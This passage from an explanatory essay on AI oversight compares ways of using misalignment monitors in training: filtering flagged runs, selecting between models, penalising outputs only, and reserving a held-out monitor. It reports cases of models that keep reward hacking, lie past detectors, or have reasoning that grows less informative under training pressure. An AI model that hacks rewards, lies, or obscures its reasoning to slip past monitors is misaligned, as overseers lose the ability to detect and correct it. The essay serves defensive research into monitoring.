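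This is modelled on human compassion. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain seems to read beliefs and turn them into reward. Byrnes holds that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and that failed predictions change beliefs while reward changes desires. The bad feeling can therefore make someone want to help without directly erasing the belief that caused it.

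Byrnes doesn't claim that this would be safe. Indirect routes remain, and human compassion often fails. In a correction of 13 February 2026, Byrnes added that the reward could still reinforce a plan that escaped the monitor if one arose by chance. Language models also have no known division between beliefs and desires. One commenter suggested applying the monitor's reward only to the weights responsible for desires, but acknowledged that these may not exist.

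Goodfire's frozen copy meets a limited version of Byrnes's condition, since the reward never updates the network that the probe reads. The drawback is that the copy can be used to evaluate only the text the trained model writes.

### Four ways to use a monitor

Developers have several options between ignoring a monitor's findings and penalising whatever it flags. They differ in what developers can still measure afterwards:

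| Option | What developers can still measure |
|---|---|
| Filter flagged runs out of the training data | Most of what the monitor could measure before, if they filter once; less if they filter repeatedly during training |
| Select between finished models | The rejected models' problems, and the chosen model's problems if they have another test |
| Penalise bad outputs only | Reasoning and activations, though the reasoning may become less informative |
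| Train on one monitor and reserve another | Whatever the reserved monitor detects that the first one misses |

Filtering removes the clearest bad examples. In the earlier case of 200 bad runs in 1,000, a monitor that catches 90% of them would leave 820 runs, of which 20 are bad. The share of bad runs falls from 20% to 2.4%, but the model now learns from the 20 that the monitor missed. According to the survey essay, MacDiarmid and colleagues filtered reward hacks out of one model's runs and trained a second model on the rest, and the second model still learned to hack.

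Selection applies much less pressure than a penalty. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), MacDermott compares selection to offering a prize to the first passer-by who can translate a phrase into French. The winner will probably speak French. A penalty is like putting the phrase on a poster in advance. Anyone can then look up the translation, so winning is almost no evidence that a person speaks French.

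The survey essay gives MacDermott's hypothetical example, in which only 10% of a developer's training methods produce a well-intentioned model, and a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. If the developer trains each model once and discards those that fail, 9% of all the models are good and pass, and another 9% are bad and pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If the developer trains against the test and the test is easy to defeat, almost every model passes, and the chance that a passing model is good stays near 10%.

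A 50% chance is still far too low for a powerful model, and reaching it would take five or six full training runs on average. If only 1% of models are good, and good models are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, selection raises the chance from 1% to just 2%. Selection works best with a second test whose errors are independent of the first's. A second test as accurate as the one in the first example would raise the chance from 50% to 90%.

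*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training can make a model's reasoning less informative even when the reward depends only on its outputs, and proposes two changes to training that reduce the problem. Redwood Research thinks this effect could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. Developers who penalise only outputs therefore still need to test whether the reasoning is informative. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that they publish such tests and prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice".

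Developers can use some monitors in training and reserve another for testing, which gives them some of the benefit of training while keeping a test. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute during training and slower, more thorough ones afterwards, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations. It acknowledges that this approach is still hypothetical. It also acknowledges that interpretability tools share assumptions about how networks represent information, so the reserved monitor may miss the same problems as those used in training.

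The accuracy of the training monitor also matters. According to the survey essay, FAR, a research organisation, found that training with a lie detector could produce models that lied less than 25% of the time if the detector caught more than about 80% of lies. Less accurate detectors could give much worse results. FAR could measure how often the models lied because its dataset showed which answers were lies, independently of the detector.

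Developers can use the same approach to check a reserved monitor before relying on it. They can take a small model with a known bad behaviour, train it against the first monitor, and measure what share of its bad runs the reserved monitor catches before and after. If that share falls from 80% to 75%, the reserved monitor is probably still a useful test for similar behaviour. If it falls to 10%, the developers should look for a different reserved monitor before they train the real model.
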